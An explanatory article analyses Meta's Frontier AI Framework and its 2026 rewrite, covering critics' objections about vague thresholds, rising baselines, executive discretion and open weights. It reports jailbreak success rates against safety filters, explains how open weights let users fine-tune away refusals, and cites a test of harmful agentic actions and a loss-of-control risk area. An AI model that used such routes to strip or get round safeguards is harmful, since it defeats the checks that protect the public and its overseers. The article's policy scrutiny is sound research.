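# AI Lab Watch and LessWrong critics on Meta's Frontier AI Framework

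## What Meta's framework said and who criticised it

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) sets out when the company would withhold an AI model, or stop developing it, because the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, criticised the policy, as did the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and some commenters on the forum LessWrong. They argued that its terms were loose, that Meta judged its own compliance, and that it placed few binding limits on the company.

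### A promise made in Seoul

A frontier safety policy is a company's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The company writes the rules before it has a finished model it wants to release. It names the abilities it will test for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had such a policy by December 2025.

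Meta came late to the idea of a safety framework. On May 21, 2024, it and fifteen other organisations agreed to the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no precaution could keep its risks below the thresholds. They also agreed to explain what part, if any, outsiders would play in checking all this.

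That same month Stein-Perlman summarised the companies' policies in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a policy, though he thought well only of Anthropic's. He wrote that Meta had nothing like one. It had started testing its Llama 3 models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons and some kinds of hacking, but had made no safety commitments that depended on the results.

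Meta published its framework on February 3, 2025, a week before the Paris summit.

Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can later add a filter or close a customer's account, but after an open release it can do neither, and it can't take the model back. Meta wrote in the framework that it intended to continue releasing models openly, which made its rules for deciding what was safe to release especially important.

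### Six outcomes and eight scenarios

Meta limited the policy to catastrophic risks from its most advanced future models, but it described which models are covered in two different ways. In the introduction, it applied the policy to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, the same wording as in the Seoul commitments. In the appendix, it defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones, which, read literally, would exclude a model that only matches its rivals.

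Within that scope, Meta first named six catastrophic outcomes, then looked for ways someone might bring each one about. From these it drew threat scenarios, which describe how a particular kind of person or group could use a model to work towards the outcome.

| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network | A model runs the whole attack on a fully patched network, from first entry to ransom or theft of secrets, far more cheaply than black-market services or in a short time |
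| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software, before defenders can fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert human teams a month or more to find, again cheaply or fast |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-form fraud | A model runs entire scams, from grooming the victim to moving the money, far below black-market cost |
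| Chemical and biological 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small cells learn enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work; small cells can reliably carry out the laboratory procedures |
| Chemical and biological 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equal to known agents, to highly skilled groups | A well-resourced group obtains such an agent and scales up production; a group improves a medium-impact agent to that level |
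| Chemical and biological 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with new properties | A group with extensive resources meaningfully speeds up work on a novel agent |

An outcome had to meet four criteria to get onto this list. It had to be plausible, meaning Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way. It had to be catastrophic, with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm. It had to be "net new", meaning nobody could already bring it about at that scale, with those people or at that cost using existing tools. Finally, its effects had to be either instantaneous or irremediable, meaning inevitable because no feasible remedy existed. Fraud as such would fail the net-new test because criminals already run long romance and investment scams, but fraud that a machine conducts from start to finish, for much less than criminals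 now charge, can pass.

For each scenario, Meta also gave examples of "enabling capabilities", the skills a model would need. For the corporate break-in, the example is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems, at a professional level. Meta first tests an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities. If the model performs well enough, Meta then tests whether it could enable the scenario itself; otherwise, training continues. These dangerous capability evaluations may include an uplift study, which measures how much the model improves people's ability to do a task. One group works with the model, a control group works with existing resources such as textbooks, the internet and older AI models, and the testers compare how far each gets.

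Meta reasons that each scenario covers an essential part of the path to the catastrophe, so if the model can't uniquely enable that part, a barrier remains and nobody can use the model to reach the catastrophe. This inference is valid only if every workable route passes through a scenario on the list. Collman, Rogero and Brewer doubted that anyone can draw up such a list in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute review of five companies' policies. Writing about DeepMind's policy, they pointed out that several quite different abilities, such as deep practical knowledge of biology or a strong general ability to learn new skills, might each be enough to help someone engineer a pathogen. A test for one set of abilities could miss a model that provides this help through another. The objection applies at least as well to Meta's scenarios.

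### Critical, high and moderate

The results of these tests place a model at one of three levels.

| Level | What the model does | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Stops development; restricts access to a small number of experts |
| High | Gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Does not release; restricts access to a core research team; works to bring the risk down to moderate |
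| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift | Releases, with security and other precautions that depend on the type of release |

Meta defined "uniquely enable", a key phrase in the framework, to mean that the threat scenario would not occur without this particular model. A mitigation is any measure that lowers a model's risk; Meta's examples include further training, misuse filters, blocking access from certain countries, and staged release. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. The lowest risk level is moderate, so no model counts as free of risk.

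When a model reaches the critical level, Meta pauses development and tries to mitigate the risk. Meanwhile, it checks whether other barriers remain between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new threat scenarios and tests the model again, after which the model can drop to the high level. Otherwise, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations. Stein-Perlman and others saw several ways around these thresholds.

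It is hard to tell from the framework whether Meta could use a model rated high-risk, the middle level, behind the scenes in Instagram. In the appendix, Meta counted running a model inside its own products as a form of release, which it called closed deployment. But in the section on evaluation, it promised only not to release a high-risk model externally.

### Meta's argument for starting from outcomes

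Meta gave three main reasons for tying its thresholds to possible outcomes, whereas other companies had mostly tied theirs to model capabilities.

The first concerned how long the rules would last. Meta argued that capabilities change as the technology develops, while the outcomes people want to prevent "tend to be more enduring". It claimed only that its thresholds would be "somewhat durable", and reserved the right to add or remove outcomes. This has proved partly right. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the rewrite of April 2026, Meta kept both risk areas from the 2025 framework and added a third, loss of control, meaning roughly that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. (Meta announced the rewrite in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a published preparedness report covering the risk tests, mitigations and release decision for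 its model Muse Spark.) The net-new criterion is also hard to reconcile with durability, because it compares each outcome with existing tools, which improve every few months.

Meta's next reason was that most of the skills in question have good uses. A model that understands laboratory protocols can help a vaccine researcher as well as a terrorist, and a model that finds flaws in code can help whoever has to repair them. A threshold based on the skill alone would apply to both uses. Meta hoped that asking whether the model would actually enable harm would avoid "over-ascribing risk" and holding back models that posed no catastrophic danger. This is probably the strongest part of its case, though Meta differs less from other companies than it implied. Anthropic's threshold for weapons, as METR reproduces it, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make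 and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like Meta's first biological outcome, it specifies a kind of attacker and a kind of harm. Meta differs mainly in how much difference the model must make before development stops.

Meta also wanted to concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, the risks it considered most urgent, rather than spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never present.

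Below the critical level, Meta would weigh benefits against risks. It conceded that nobody can measure the benefits well. Faster scientific research, for instance, is very hard to value, and people disagree about how much an economic gain matters to society. But Meta held that ignoring benefits would also be a mistake, since a company might then choose precautions that remove most of a model's usefulness along with the danger. It also argued that open release lets outside researchers download and examine a model, which improves everyone's understanding of the risks, including Meta's.

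### The critics and what each of them wrote

Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch in April 2024 to collect steps AI companies could take to make their work safer, and to grade the companies on them. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He later rebuilt the scorecard, on which Meta did poorly, and said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He has not maintained it since September 2025, so it doesn't cover Meta's 2026 rewrite.

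His response to the 2025 framework, a LessWrong post titled *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025), is short and reads like a set of notes, mostly about missing detail. He found nothing specific on how Meta would assess risk, thought the bar for the cyber outcomes was very high, and called the commitment "very high-level", a fault he also saw in OpenAI's policy. The mitigations did not look promising to him, as far as Meta had described them. He also pointed to loopholes, including how easily Meta could avoid ever having to stop development. Even so, he understood Meta to be promising to keep the weights to itself if it built a model with dangerous capabilities, and to make the safeguards reasonably hard to break if it offered that model through its own servers.

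Mowshowitz made the larger case about discretion and accountability in February 2025, when he reviewed Meta's framework alongside a new version of DeepMind's. He said at the outset that he would not give Meta the benefit of the doubt. In his reading, Meta had described a process that ends with its leaders deciding, without saying what would make them decide one way or the other. Meta could also change its list of outcomes whenever it liked, and it had set itself no special procedure for loosening the rules. He thought the weighing of benefits made this worse, because such a policy is meant to fix the precautions in advance, and when the moment comes a company will always find reasons to go ahead. He also objected that Meta had left out nuclear and radiological weapons and mass persuasion, and had treated AI that speeds up AI research only as something that might make its listed threats worse.

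Mowshowitz criticised the framework harshly but found some merit in it. He considered the cyber scenarios a good-faith effort and the chemical and biological ones serviceable within their limits. He was pleasantly surprised that Meta planned to test each model with the tools an attacker might add to it. He also thought it better that Meta had published a policy people could argue with than none at all.

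Some complaints came from outside this circle. Three days after Meta released its document, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*. The group welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open models. But it questioned the word "uniquely" and the exclusive focus on deliberate misuse, and concluded that the United States needed binding, independent safety tests.

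Two commenters on LessWrong were warmer than Stein-Perlman. One of them, Aidan O'Gara, wrote that he was very happy to see the framework, which he called "a meaningfully stronger commitment" against deploying dangerous capabilities than he had expected from Meta. He thanked the people who had pushed companies to make such promises. He also raised one of the sharper technical objections, that the high and critical levels may not really differ.

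Campbell Hutcheson was glad to see more of these policies because he expected them to become the basis for an industry audit standard and then for a law. He thought the companies would find it easier to converge if their policies were already similar. California soon enacted such a law. Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in its December 2025 survey, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. An agreed audit standard has been slower to appear, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the companies' policies against its own 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in AI and in older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

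## Are the risk thresholds too vague to bind Meta?

The risk levels bind Meta only if a test result could put a model in one of the top two levels even when Meta wants to release it. Stein-Perlman, Mowshowitz and O'Gara each pointed to wording that might let Meta avoid that classification. Meta changed much of that wording in the 2026 framework, where a model counts as "substantially contributing" to a threat scenario if it is a material factor in the outcome.

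| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: test | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context |
| Critical: measure | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
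| High: test | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario without enabling it | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High: measure | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| "Net new" outcome | Nobody can achieve it with existing tools and resources | Nobody can achieve it with existing tools and resources, leaving out general-purpose AI |
| Control group in an uplift study | Has existing resources, including existing AI models | The same |

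### Choosing the deployment context

Stein-Perlman thought Meta could easily avoid having to stop development. Under the 2025 framework, a model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta proposes the context. Suppose a model can break into well-protected corporate networks unaided. If Meta plans to publish the weights, it cannot control the risk. If it instead proposes to offer the model only to a few dozen vetted security firms, the risk looks manageable and the model isn't critical. Meta could also point to a filter that blocks nearly every programming request. Few people would want the product, but the filter would make it safe enough that Meta could no longer say mitigation was impossible. Stein-Perlman saw the same weakness in OpenAI's stop condition.

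To some extent this is sensible, because a model that only vetted defenders can use is much less dangerous than the same model on a public download site. Stein-Perlman himself read the policy as mostly a promise to keep dangerous weights private, and a narrower deployment keeps that promise. Meta also said it would pause development to investigate as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario.

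This defence covers only harm that comes through deployment, though. A thief who copies the weights isn't limited to the deployment Meta had proposed. Meta relied on security to prevent theft, but at the critical level it promised security only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it did not attach to the high level. Meta could also end the pause once it had "identified" adequate mitigations, even if it had not built them.

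Meta closed part of this gap in 2026. A model is now also critical if continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario. For chemical and biological risks, that includes theft of the weights, use inside Meta, and the model acting on its own, so a model can meet this test even if Meta releases it only to safer customers. Meta also says it will continue developing a critical model only after it has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is stricter than requiring only that it has identified such safeguards. The table of thresholds is looser, allowing development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta would determine.

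How Meta deploys a model also affects what it tests. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, the public could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products. Meta therefore put off a full assessment of whether the model could help create novel biological weapons, although it believed the risks might be similar to those it had found for known agents. It also skipped tests of malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards, because outsiders did not have the weights. Skipping those tests makes sense for a closed model, but the delay on novel weapons is harder to defend. Meta said a future deployment would trigger that assessment, and in July it opened the next version to outside developers. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high rating for the two outcomes involving known weapons and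 gives no separate rating for novel ones.

### A baseline that rises with each release

Stein-Perlman's other loophole was in the definition of an uplift study, which lets the control group use existing AI models. If a model already on the market is about as dangerous, given how its owner deploys it, then Meta's model adds little and Meta may release it. Mowshowitz worried in particular that Meta might find a dangerous ability in a competitor's closed model and use it to justify releasing a similar model openly, which would create risks that the closed one did not.

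Small improvements between models can also add up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of untrained volunteers can complete a difficult laboratory task with textbooks and the internet, each new model makes people 20% more likely to succeed than the last, and Meta counts an improvement as significant only if it reaches 50%.

| Release | Share who succeed | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no AI |
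|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 20.7% | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 20% | 149% |

If each release raises people's success rate by 20%, then after five releases they succeed about 2.5 times as often as they did without AI (1.2 multiplied by itself five times is 2.49). But testers who compare each release with its predecessor never see an increase near the 50% line. If they had kept comparing against people without AI, the third release would have crossed it. The result would be the same if several companies took turns releasing the models, and each could truthfully call its own contribution small.

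In Meta's defence, holding back a single model prevents little harm if anyone can already download another that helps as much and is as easy to misuse. But a rival's model is harder to misuse than one on someone's own computer if it refuses most dangerous requests and its owner can ban users. A careful study would give the control group the rival's model with its safeguards on, and an open model might then show a large uplift. Meta's definition didn't require this comparison. The defence also doesn't address accumulation, since it could be used for every release in the table.

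The 2026 framework solves part of the problem. Meta now asks whether people could bring about an outcome without general-purpose AI, and most of its cyber scenarios compare cost and time with what attackers could manage "absent Frontier AI capabilities". These baselines don't rise when a rival releases a better model. But Meta didn't change its definition of an uplift study, and it still says it defines its weapons thresholds by uplift. A biology trial could therefore still compare a new model with last year's.

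Meta's practice has been better than its definition. For Muse Spark, it worked with the AI company Faculty to write 44 tasks based on the obstacles that normally prevent chemical and biological attacks. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task, and an answer that earned at least half the points counted as possibly enabling. Muse Spark reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 tasks on planning and carrying out an attack. The best open-weight model in the comparison did so on 8, 9 and 12. Meta rated Muse Spark high based on what it could do, even though it could have argued that the model added almost nothing to what people could already download. These were automated tests with no human control group, so they don't show how Meta would interpret an actual uplift study.

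### Whether high and critical really differ

O'Gara suspected that the high and critical levels were the same. He pointed out that people have already made biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks showed. If a model makes such an attack cheaper, there must be some budget at which the attack was out of reach before and is possible now, and at that budget the model uniquely enables the attack. So any model that gives uplift towards an already possible harm should count as critical, which would leave nothing for the high level to cover.

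The argument depends on being free to choose the budget. For the cyber scenarios, Meta had loosely fixed it at significantly less than the black-market price "and/or in short amount of time". Say hired hackers charge $100,000 for a break-in and Meta takes "significantly less" to mean half (both figures are again invented). A model that cuts the cost to $40,000 enables the scenario. One that cuts it to $80,000 gives attackers real help without enabling the scenario, so it can fall under the high level. In biology, Meta specified the attackers, a small cell of people with low or moderate skill, instead of a price. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, so they don't show that such a cell could do the same.

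O'Gara's conclusion therefore seems too strong, but the boundary he questioned is unclear. The upper limit of the high level depends on how Meta interprets "significant", which it did not define. The appendix creates the opposite problem. Meta described a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and added that the scenario would not occur without this particular model. Once a rival has an equally good model, hardly any model could meet that test, so the critical level would be the empty one. Mowshowitz thought significant uplift, taken literally, was a reasonable standard for withholding a model, but he couldn't reconcile it with the rest of the document, where a threat seemed to count only if this one model made it possible.

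In 2026 Meta removed the sentence about "this particular model" and moved the boundary between high and critical. A model is now usually high if deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario, and critical if merely continuing to develop it could. This answers O'Gara in most cases. Meta's change log says "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both levels. That makes the change sound stricter than it was, because the 2025 high level required only significant uplift, though Meta did lower the bar for critical. For high, Meta replaced the undefined term "significant" with "substantially contribute", which it defines only loosely, since it doesn't say how large a part a model must play to be a material factor.

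### From critical back to high

Under the 2025 framework, Meta could lower a model's risk rating from critical to high if it found another barrier to the catastrophe and added it as a new threat scenario. For example, the model might be able to guide a group through the laboratory work, but the group would still have no way to spread the pathogen.

Mowshowitz objected that the barrier might not last. A year later, another model or better tools might solve the problem of spreading the pathogen, and any weights Meta had already released would still be in circulation. Because a company can't undo such a release, it needs to consider whether existing barriers will last, which Meta was not doing.

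The best answer is that Meta was also not supposed to release a high-risk model until it had brought the risk down to moderate, so the reclassification only allowed development to continue. This protection is real for a model that stays on Meta's servers but much weaker for one with open weights, because users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing.

The reclassification also fits badly with Meta's definition. A model was critical if it uniquely enabled "at least one" threat scenario that might be sufficient for a catastrophe. Adding a scenario that the model can't enable doesn't change whether it enables the original one. To lower the rating, Meta would have to decide that the original scenario was no longer sufficient, and the framework didn't explain how Meta would decide that.

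Meta dropped this procedure from the 2026 framework. It now tries to write scenarios that cover the whole path to an outcome, and admits in a footnote that it cannot have anticipated all of them. Before an open release, Meta plans to assume that attackers can retrain the model, and to train the model in the dangerous subject to see how capable it might become. Together, these changes address most of Mowshowitz's objection. But Meta still tests models with tools from "the current ecosystem", so it could miss what a released model will be able to do with future tools.

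### The missing numbers

Numbers would have narrowed Meta's discretion on most of these points. Meta explained in the 2025 framework that the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust" to measure uplift definitively, so experts would have to weigh the evidence. This argument has some merit, because nobody knows which score on a virology test corresponds to a successful attack. But a company can use a provisional number to trigger further testing without claiming that the number measures danger, and Meta did so fourteen months later.

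Meta's new cyber rule starts with simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts allowed at each. Meta rates a model moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% in every category. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts as high for now, and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. The model stays high if, for example, it completes one realistic attack on a network of several machines within ten attempts without setting off alarms, or if it produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. An outsider who saw the results could usually tell whether a model had passed.

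Muse Spark went through this process in April. It solved 79.0% of Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, within ten attempts. In the harder tests that followed, it completed none of ten attacks across multiple machines. Meta rated its cyber risk as moderate.

For biology, Meta gave figures for safeguards but not for how capable a model must be before it substantially contributes to a biological attack. As an example of what it would accept, Meta described a model that refuses or answers safely on at least 80% of BioTIER, a set of prompts about dangerous biology, and on at least 40% when testers use common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers 60% of the time under a well-known jailbreak and still pass, although Meta said it might ask for more where the risks were greater.

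A company that sets its own limits can set them where its model will pass. Meta's example limit for loss of control was a score of at most 50% on a test of how often a model takes harmful actions while working as an agent. Meta's Muse Spark scored 47.7%, in a report published the same month. This doesn't prove that Meta fitted the limit to the model, but 50% is very lenient when two competitors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored zero.

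### Muse Spark 1.1 under both versions

Muse Spark 1.1, from July 2026, is a useful test of whether the thresholds bind, because Meta rated it high in two domains and then released it to outside developers.

| Domain | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cyber | High, because Meta could not rule it out | Moderate or lower |
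| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

On cyber risk, the model solved 97.0% of Cybench within ten attempts. It also completed one of the ten multi-machine attacks, but only once in twenty attempts. It was well behind the leaders at turning known flaws into working attacks. It managed 5 of 869 in two hours, while OpenAI reported 216 for its GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta adopted the high rating as a precaution. As with biology in April, it did not treat the existence of more dangerous models as a reason to rate its own lower.

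The deployed system refused 97.7% of the BioTIER prompts in English and 96.8% under attack, far above Meta's thresholds of 80% and 40%. This is strong evidence for the biological safeguards, but the attacks were fixed templates, and a determined person would change tactics after each refusal.

Meta did use adaptive attackers in the cyber tests, and more of their attacks succeeded. With all the safeguards on, they succeeded on 3.9% of the most serious requests when they could rewrite both the user's message and the developer's instructions. On RedCode, a public test of whether a model will write or run harmful code, they succeeded 12.0% of the time over conversations of up to ten turns. Meta acknowledged that adaptive jailbreaks remain unsolved, and said it also monitors for persistent misuse. It has set no pass mark for cyber refusals, so nobody can check whether 12.0% was low enough. Meta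 concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

The 2025 wording is ambiguous about what Meta would have had to do. If Meta had compared the model with existing AI models, it might have rated the risk moderate and released the model without any of these safeguards. If Meta had rated the risk high, the table of thresholds allowed a release once the risk was reduced to moderate. But Meta's separate promise not to release a high-risk model externally had no such exception, so a strict reading of that promise rules out the July launch.

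The table is probably the better guide, because Meta based its release decisions on residual risk. So "deploy with mitigations" mostly spells out what "do not release" already allowed. But the 2026 framework has no equivalent of the 2025 promise, which someone could have quoted to try to block the launch.

Meta has since released newer models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Muse Spark 1.3 was out and that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the Muse Wonder models followed in October. The refusal rates for Muse Spark 1.1 came from a system running on Meta's own servers, with filters around the model. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the filters and train away its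 refusals, so Meta would need different evidence to rate an open release as moderate risk.

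## Who decides, and what can outsiders check?

In its 2025 framework, Meta described how it would judge whether a model's test results and safeguards are good enough for release, but it left most of the decision to the discretion of people it did not name.

### How Meta would approve a release in 2025

Meta divided the process into three stages. During planning, staff would compare the intended model with similar models from Meta and other companies to predict what it could do and choose which tests to run. If they expected it to go well beyond existing models, they would also look for new kinds of catastrophe it might make possible. Next, people from departments such as engineering, legal and policy would assess the risks, with outside experts "where appropriate", and Meta would test the model and add mitigations.

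In the last stage, the relevant research or product teams would review the residual risk, joined by a broader group of reviewers "as needed". A leadership team would then ask for more testing or information, require more mitigations, or approve the release. Meta didn't list outright refusal as an option, though leaders could prevent a release by repeatedly sending the model back. It also didn't say who sat on the leadership team or whether anyone independent of the product could block a launch.

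The framework left several decisions to the judgment of Meta's staff and senior decision-makers instead of setting rules. Meta had no fixed set of evaluations, so staff would choose tests to suit the model and the latest research. Senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment of uplift, which determined whether a model counted as high or moderate risk. They would therefore have the final say on a finding that could block a launch, even if they wanted to launch the model.

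The clause on weighing benefits gave Meta more discretion because it covered high-risk models as well as moderate-risk ones. The table of thresholds still ruled out releasing a high-risk model, so on a charitable reading, benefits could affect only the choice of precautions. But Meta never said that benefits couldn't influence its decision about whether uplift was "significant", and outsiders couldn't tell whether an expected benefit had affected the rating. In 2026 Meta kept the section on benefits almost unchanged but dropped the sentence that applied it to every model below critical risk.

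### The case for deciding in advance

Mowshowitz thought this much discretion defeated the purpose of fixing precautions in advance. If Meta's leaders can go ahead whenever they see enough benefit, the policy rules out only releases that would look stupid at the time, which a sensible company would avoid anyway. He accepted that some risk is worth taking, but wanted Meta to set the limits before it had a reason to move them. For the same reason, he wanted the policy to be harder to loosen than to tighten.

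Meta didn't need to know how to measure uplift to say who decides and who must agree to a change in the rules. Its reason for leaving out numbers, that the science of evaluation was too immature, doesn't explain why it didn't give this information.

The timing of the 2026 rewrite illustrates Mowshowitz's worry. Meta dated the new framework April 7, and Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported the model's launch on April 8. Meta must have known a lot about Muse Spark's performance when it settled the release rules. Some of the new rules were stricter than the old ones, but Meta did not commit to them well before the launch.

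### "Commercially practicable"

A comment on LessWrong objected to the words "commercially practicable", which limited Meta's promise to secure a critical model against theft. The commenter appears to be Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project. He joked that with such a disclaimer, a company might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asks. He took the words to mean that Meta would protect the model if doing so was in its interest, which is how a company decides everything. He didn't consider the promise a commitment, but he still thought it was good for companies to state their intentions publicly, and that this might help turn the standards into law.

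This reading is a little too harsh. "Practicable" normally means that something can be done, not that it is profitable, and American contract law rarely excuses a company just because keeping a promise has become more expensive. The phrase also qualified only the security measures, not the promise to stop development. But in 2025 only Meta interpreted its policy. Protection against a capable foreign intelligence service is expensive and slows researchers down, so the company would be most tempted to use the exception when a theft would do the most harm. In 2026 Meta kept the phrase and replaced the rule that only "a small number of experts" could access a critical model with a promise of "heightened access controls".

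Mowshowitz also wrote that the framework had no section on governance. This is wrong, because the second section is called "Governance & transparency", and he discussed its contents later in the same review. His complaint makes more sense as one about accountability, since Meta named no responsible officer or outside auditor and set no penalty for breaking the rules. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced, had promised to assign roles and responsibilities for meeting them. Meta may have done this internally, but a reader of the framework couldn't tell. In February, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most signatories, including Meta, had not fulfilled every part of the commitments.

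### Open weights as an outside check

Meta did offer outsiders one way to check its work through open release, which it presented as a source of accountability because anyone can test a model they have downloaded.

The history of Meta's public hacking tests gives this argument some support. Stein-Perlman recounted that Meta had recorded low scores on one version, CyberSecEval 2, and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. Other researchers repeated the tests but let the model reason step by step and use tools, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's low scores had not shown that it was harmless. The researchers could find the mistake because Meta had published the tests. In CyberSecEval 3, Meta acknowledged the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but still used the same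 method.

Mowshowitz granted that open release leads to better testing, but pointed out that the testing happens after the release, which Meta can't reverse. He thought testing at that point mostly meant seeing whether things go wrong. Weights also reveal little about how a company made a model. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave Meta points for its Llama 4 disclosures on only 7 of the first 27 questions, which cover training data, computing and energy. Meta did not disclose how it had processed the data. Someone who finds that a model gives little information about dangerous pathogens therefore can't easily tell whether Meta removed that material before training or trained the model to withhold it. The difference matters because withheld knowledge is easier to recover.

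### What Meta published about Llama 4

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was Meta's first major model after the framework. Stein-Perlman complained that Meta said it had tested the models for biological and cyber risks but didn't share the results.

The model card, Meta's published description of the models, mostly supports him. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies, reproduces a passage from the card in which Meta said it had worked with experts and paid special attention to weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. On cyberattacks, Meta also concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, but it published no scores to support this. On weapons, it described its tests but not their results. Stein-Perlman considered Meta's earlier tests of Llama 3 perfunctory, but Meta had at least reported them in a paper.

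Meta did not break its framework by withholding the results. It had said only that it planned "to continue sharing relevant information" about its evaluations, through documents such as model cards, and had not promised to publish scores, a risk rating or its reasons for a release. Signatories to the Seoul commitments went further and promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their frameworks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. Those exceptions might cover the details of a weapons test, but they hardly explain why Meta didn't state its overall conclusion.

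Kahn reported that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on some benchmarks. The benchmarks tested general performance, not safety, but the admission shows why outsiders want results they can reproduce instead of taking Meta's word.

### Stein-Perlman on retraining open models

Meta published much more about its next open model, Code World Model, which writes and reasons about computer code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated May 11, 2026, but Meta had already summarised the assessment in *CWM* (2025), its October paper on the model. In his short post about the report, Stein-Perlman treats the release as news, so he probably wrote it in autumn 2025, well before the 2026 framework. He called the preparedness report Meta's best evaluation report to date, but described the framework itself as more or less meaningless.

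Meta compared Code World Model with three other models whose weights were already public. Meta reasoned that releasing Code World Model would add little risk if it was no more dangerous than those three.

| Model | Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | Private software-exploitation challenges solved, of 12 | Practice machines fully compromised, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 10 | 1 | 0 |
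| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 2 | 0 |

Meta's model also performed no better than the other models in biology, and Meta rated its risk moderate. Stein-Perlman thought the tests were mediocre but accepted that this might not matter much, because Meta only had to show that its model was weaker than models people could already download.

Meta left out malicious fine-tuning on the grounds that a malicious user was probably not an expert in developing language models. Stein-Perlman called this assumption "totally wrong". Anyone with the weights can undo the safety training, or train the model in dangerous skills, and then publish the altered version. An attacker who isn't an expert can therefore use a model that an expert has already altered.

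Stein-Perlman wasn't sure that the omission changed the result. Models rarely refuse most of the tests Meta used, some of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so removing the refusals might not raise the scores. People can also retrain the other three models, but Meta would still need to show that its own model doesn't gain more from dangerous training than those models do, which it had not tested. Meta acknowledged that models sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a hacking challenge, perhaps because of their safety training, and that fine-tuning would give a fuller picture. It cited OpenAI's earlier work on gpt-oss-120b, one of the models in Meta's own comparison, as an example of this method.

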